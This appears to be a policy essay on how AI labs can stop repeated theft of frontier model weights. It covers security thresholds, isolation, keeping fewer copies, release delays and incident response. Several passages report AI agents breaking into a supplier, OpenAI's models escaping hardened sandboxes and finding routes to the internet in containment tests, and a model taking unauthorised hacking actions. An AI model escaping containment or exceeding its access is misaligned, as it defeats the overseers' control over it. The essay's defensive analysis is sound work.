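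OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* rightly requires safeguards for a Critical model while it is still in development, regardless of release plans. For Astra, OpenAI listed isolated testing environments, restricted network access, stronger weight protection and encryption, and more monitoring. OpenAI didn't say which class of attacker these measures should stop, so outsiders can't match them to one of RAND's security levels.

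Critical is too high a threshold for triggering protection of weights against repeat theft. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High, yet Sol was one of the two models whose agents broke into Hugging Face, an OpenAI supplier. The break-in shows that a model rated below Critical can get into a real supplier, although it doesn't prove that Sol would pass the test above.

Critical could also become too low a threshold, because it measures a model's ability without comparing the model with the alternatives. Once free models reach that level, a lab's next model could be Critical and still give a thief little new capability.

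Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, sets four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, and one for AI that can automate or greatly speed up research. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July. The policy changes that Anthropic listed in its August risk report included new thresholds for automated research and novel weapons, but none for hacking. Ai.rud.is described this as odd, because hacking had driven more of the changes in that risk report than anything else.

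In its policy, Anthropic treats weight theft as a way someone could cause a catastrophe. For novel biological weapons and automated research, it recommends that developers make a strong case that theft won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, and says this would probably require security at about SL4. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. The first version of the policy was stricter. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

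Hacking ability seems to have come before the ability to automate research, so the threshold for automated research probably can't substitute for a hacking threshold. In August, two months after releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, though with less confidence than before.

Neither company's trigger depends on whether a thief could use the stolen model to steal the next one. Anthropic's list of security risks does include attackers using its own models against its systems. OpenAI's definition of Critical would cover an attack on a lab, because a lab is a hardened target, but the August announcement doesn't mention a stolen Astra being used against OpenAI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised changes to the framework, so the company could add this test.

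### Security takes longer to build than models

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic announced a leading model about every two and a half months. The strongest forms of security take far longer to put in place. The SL5 Standard, a set of requirements from May 2026 for reaching RAND's top security level, has a target date of 2028 or 2029.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed that the White House coordinate a two-to-three-year "sprint" covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and security operations. The aim is to have the tools ready so that the government and companies can raise security quickly if they need to, even if they don't use all of them at once.

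| Project | Time needed | New leading models in that time, at Anthropic's 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's forecast for SL3 to SL5, as a top government priority | About 12 months | About 5 |
| SL5 Standard | 13 to 37 months from December 2026 | 5 to 15 |
| IFP's sprint | 24 to 36 months | 10 to 14 |

The last column overstates how many models would need a separate decision, because not every release is a large improvement. But a lab that starts building SL5 when a model passes the test will finish long after open-weight models have caught up with that model. A two-year sprint would have had to start in April 2024, the year RAND published its definition of SL5, to be ready for Mythos Preview, and one that starts now would be ready for the models of 2029.

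IFP suggests small pilot sites that could help sooner than the rest of its proposal. The defence or energy department would build them, and they could run models but not train them. In an emergency, they could house a model that turns out, after training, to need much better protection. That suits a lab that has just had a surprise like Astra, if it is willing to keep the model from most customers, because a small site couldn't serve them all. Full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

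### What a lab can do sooner

A lab probably gets the most protection for its money by keeping fewer copies of the weights and helping the suppliers closest to them. Delaying a model is the most expensive option and can make a theft more rewarding.

Stronger security during training can delay work and use a lot of computing power, as OpenAI found in August. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Many other jobs had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems. Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

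OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its own models, but the same barriers also hinder a thief. It designed its network controls so that compromising one job or service wouldn't by itself open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. It then had its strongest models attack the barriers. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Such holes in a hardened system are worrying, though OpenAI's own models were able to find them.

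The main objection to isolating a model is that the isolation can't last. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes during research, close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against misuse once customers do. By that last stage, the weights have to be on machines that handle requests from the internet. Isolation is still worthwhile because a model stolen before release would stay ahead of free models the longest.

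Storing fewer copies is simpler. As an invented example, if each place that holds the weights has an independent 2% chance of having them stolen in a year, ten places give an 18% chance of at least one theft, and three give 6%. In practice, thieves would look for the weakest place, so the lab should remove the least secure copies first. Training also produces checkpoints, saved versions that let the lab resume after a crash. Late checkpoints are nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model, and staff can easily forget about them.

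Restricting where a model runs makes service slower and gives the lab less flexibility, since a lab short of chips wants to run its model wherever it can rent them. Deleting retired models is less disruptive but does less to reduce the risk of repeat theft, because free models have usually caught up with the retired ones. Deletion also conflicts with Anthropic's November 2025 promise to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Anthropic could keep that promise by storing encrypted copies on machines with no network connection.

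Labs can also help their suppliers find and fix flaws. Anthropic was already doing this through Project Glasswing, and in October it launched the Anthropic Cyber Mission, which its *Security* page describes as a long-term commitment to securing "the systems everyone depends on." OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief advantage before the strongest hacking models become widely available. It calls for governments to require that AI developers, the services that host models and the businesses that use them each secure the systems they control.

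Both efforts are broad, and a lab worried about repeat theft needs a narrower one. The lab should start with its cloud hosts and the makers of software that runs near the weights. It should pay for fixing flaws as well as finding them, because fixing them is now the slower part. IFP's sprint would help the lab identify these suppliers, since it includes a government map of the hardware and software that AI companies depend on.

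The strongest objection is that every outside account adds a way to reach the model, as the contractors who got into Mythos Preview showed. But the lab can at least close an account.

A lab could also take hacking skill out of the version that most customers use. Filters can't do this, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. The lab would have to train two sets of weights and keep the set that is better at hacking on a few well-guarded machines. Most thieves could then reach only the weaker set.

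Removing a model's hacking skill would be expensive and might not work. Finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as finding any other bug, so the model may also become worse at programming, which many customers pay for it to do. Defenders would also lose a useful tool. A thief could retrain the weakened model, and the cost would depend on how thoroughly the lab had removed the skill. The option looks weak against a state and somewhat better against a gang that has no team to train models.

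The last option is delay. On 30 November Anthropic said it would hold back its latest frontier model for six weeks and limit employees' use of it (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The reasons were misuse by outsiders and unauthorised actions by the model, such as hacking. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

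Delaying a release carries a risk that delaying training doesn't, because the weights already exist and can be stolen. On the earlier assumptions, a six-week release delay would stretch the thief's window of advantage from 2.5 months to nearly four, if nobody else matched the model in that time. The delay also keeps the weights on fewer machines and gives the lab time to repair its systems. It helps if the lab uses the time for repairs, but otherwise makes matters worse.

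The objection to any long delay is that competitors could get ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants AI development to slow down but rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would require an international agreement.

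Their disagreement is about controlling AI, which may well take longer than securing weights. But even Dean's 12 months to reach SL5 would be a long time for one company to pause. A pause of a few weeks to fix known vulnerabilities is much easier to defend. A lab that refuses every delay to stay ahead may lose its lead to theft anyway.

### If free models catch up anyway

Someone could object that none of these measures is worth heavy spending, because open-weight models will match the protected model within about half a year and make the secret worthless.

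The objection is a good reason to limit spending on protecting a single model, but labs keep releasing new models, and most of the protection carries over from one to the next. A lab with a 6.5-month lead over free models and a new release every 2.5 months would have about three models ahead of the free ones at any time. It could give those three its strongest protection and relax it for each model as free ones catch up, unless that model is dangerous for some other reason.

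Hidden access that an attacker plants during the window may also remain after the window closes. Once a free model catches up, every attacker has the same tool. The lab therefore still needs many of the same network defences to protect its newest weights, whether or not anyone has stolen an old model.

### Responding to a theft

A lab can't recall stolen weights, so its response should concentrate on preventing the next theft, and it shouldn't wait for proof of the first. In the earlier estimate, an attacker has a 20% chance of stealing the next model without a copy of an earlier one, 31 to 45% with a copy the lab doesn't know about, and 10% after a serious response. If the lab thinks there is a 30% chance that someone has taken its weights, responding as though the theft were certain would cut the risk to its next model by about 13 to 18 percentage points. More than half of that benefit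 can come from the case where nothing was stolen, because the same work makes a first theft harder.

The lab should first remove any access the thief still has. It should cut outbound connections from the systems that hold weights, save the logs, and replace passwords and keys at the same time, so that the thief can't use an old one to collect the new ones. LastPass's experience suggests that the lab should also replace encrypted keys and check the home computers of the few employees who can decrypt them. The lab should use clean copies to rebuild servers the thief controlled. Staff should plan the work on a separate system, since an intruder may be reading the company's email.

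Some investigators prefer to watch an intruder quietly and learn how far the break-in extends before they reveal that they have noticed it. That can make sense when the intruder is after documents, but it is too risky while the intruder is still copying out model weights. If the lab wants more time to watch, it can slow the transfer to a very low rate.

The lab also needs an exact list of what the thief took. Along with the weights, the thief may have taken the software that runs them, a network map, or a backlog of unfixed flaws. If the thief took the backlog, the lab should fix those flaws first.

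Next, the lab should use the stolen model to attack its own systems. It should run the version the thief has, with the safeguards off. The tests should start from each point the thief reached, and the model should have the code and maps the thief may have copied. A newer model will find more weaknesses, but the stolen version is the better guide to what the thief will find first. The lab should also use a leading open-weight model, because the thief can. It can also ask the stolen model about the lab's network and staff. If the answers include real server names or the location of the weights, the lab can change them.

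Repairs will take longer than the search. If the thief needs about a month to get the copy working, a lab that notices the theft on the first day has about a month to prepare. Serious open-source flaws in Project Glasswing took two weeks to fix on average. At that pace, a month is enough for well-maintained programs but not for neglected ones, and the lab should disconnect whatever it can't fix in time. The lab may also learn of the theft too late to use that month. The security professionals in Dean's poll gave the US government only a 47% chance of learning of a theft within a month, and a lab that took longer than that would start its search after the thief had started attacking.

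Suppliers need a warning within days, starting with those that hold weights or have standing access to the lab's network. Unlike FireEye, a lab can't list the flaws to patch, but it can tell suppliers which model was stolen and how it behaved in tests, and give them supervised access to it so they can search their own systems for flaws. The warning will probably leak, alerting the thief that the lab has noticed. It is still worth sending, because a supplier that hasn't heard about the theft has no reason to hurry its repairs.

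The lab should also tell the government about the theft at the same time. Intelligence agencies may be able to see who is running the copy, and they can warn targets that the lab has no connection with. The law won't always require a lab to report a theft. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is one of several AI laws covered by OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. As passed in 2025, the act counts stolen weights as a reportable incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. It wouldn't require a lab to report a quiet theft by a spy agency, followed by a quiet attack on a supplier, if nobody was hurt.

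The lab then has to reconsider the schedule for its next model. If the thief might still be inside the training systems, the lab should stop training there, because the thief could steal each new checkpoint. Once the lab is reasonably sure that the thief is out, it wants the next model soon, because that model will be better than the stolen one at finding flaws. The lab can run it on a few isolated machines to defend itself and its closest suppliers before customers get it. Johnson reports that Anthropic is planning to experiment with a two-week delay before it uses a frontier model to train future ones. A lab could use such a delay to search for flaws in this way.

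The delay should last as long as the repairs take. Waiting instead until free models catch up with the stolen copy would achieve little, because it would not make the lab's systems any safer. If the next model is the stolen one with further training, the lab should also tighten its upload limits, because the thief may need to take only the part that changed.

Labs can rehearse much of this. IFP proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA stage quarterly attacks on important AI systems, using zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. One exercise each year could begin with the attackers holding a copy of the lab's current model. The lab would find out how long it takes to replace every key and reach every supplier, and whether the copy helped the attackers.
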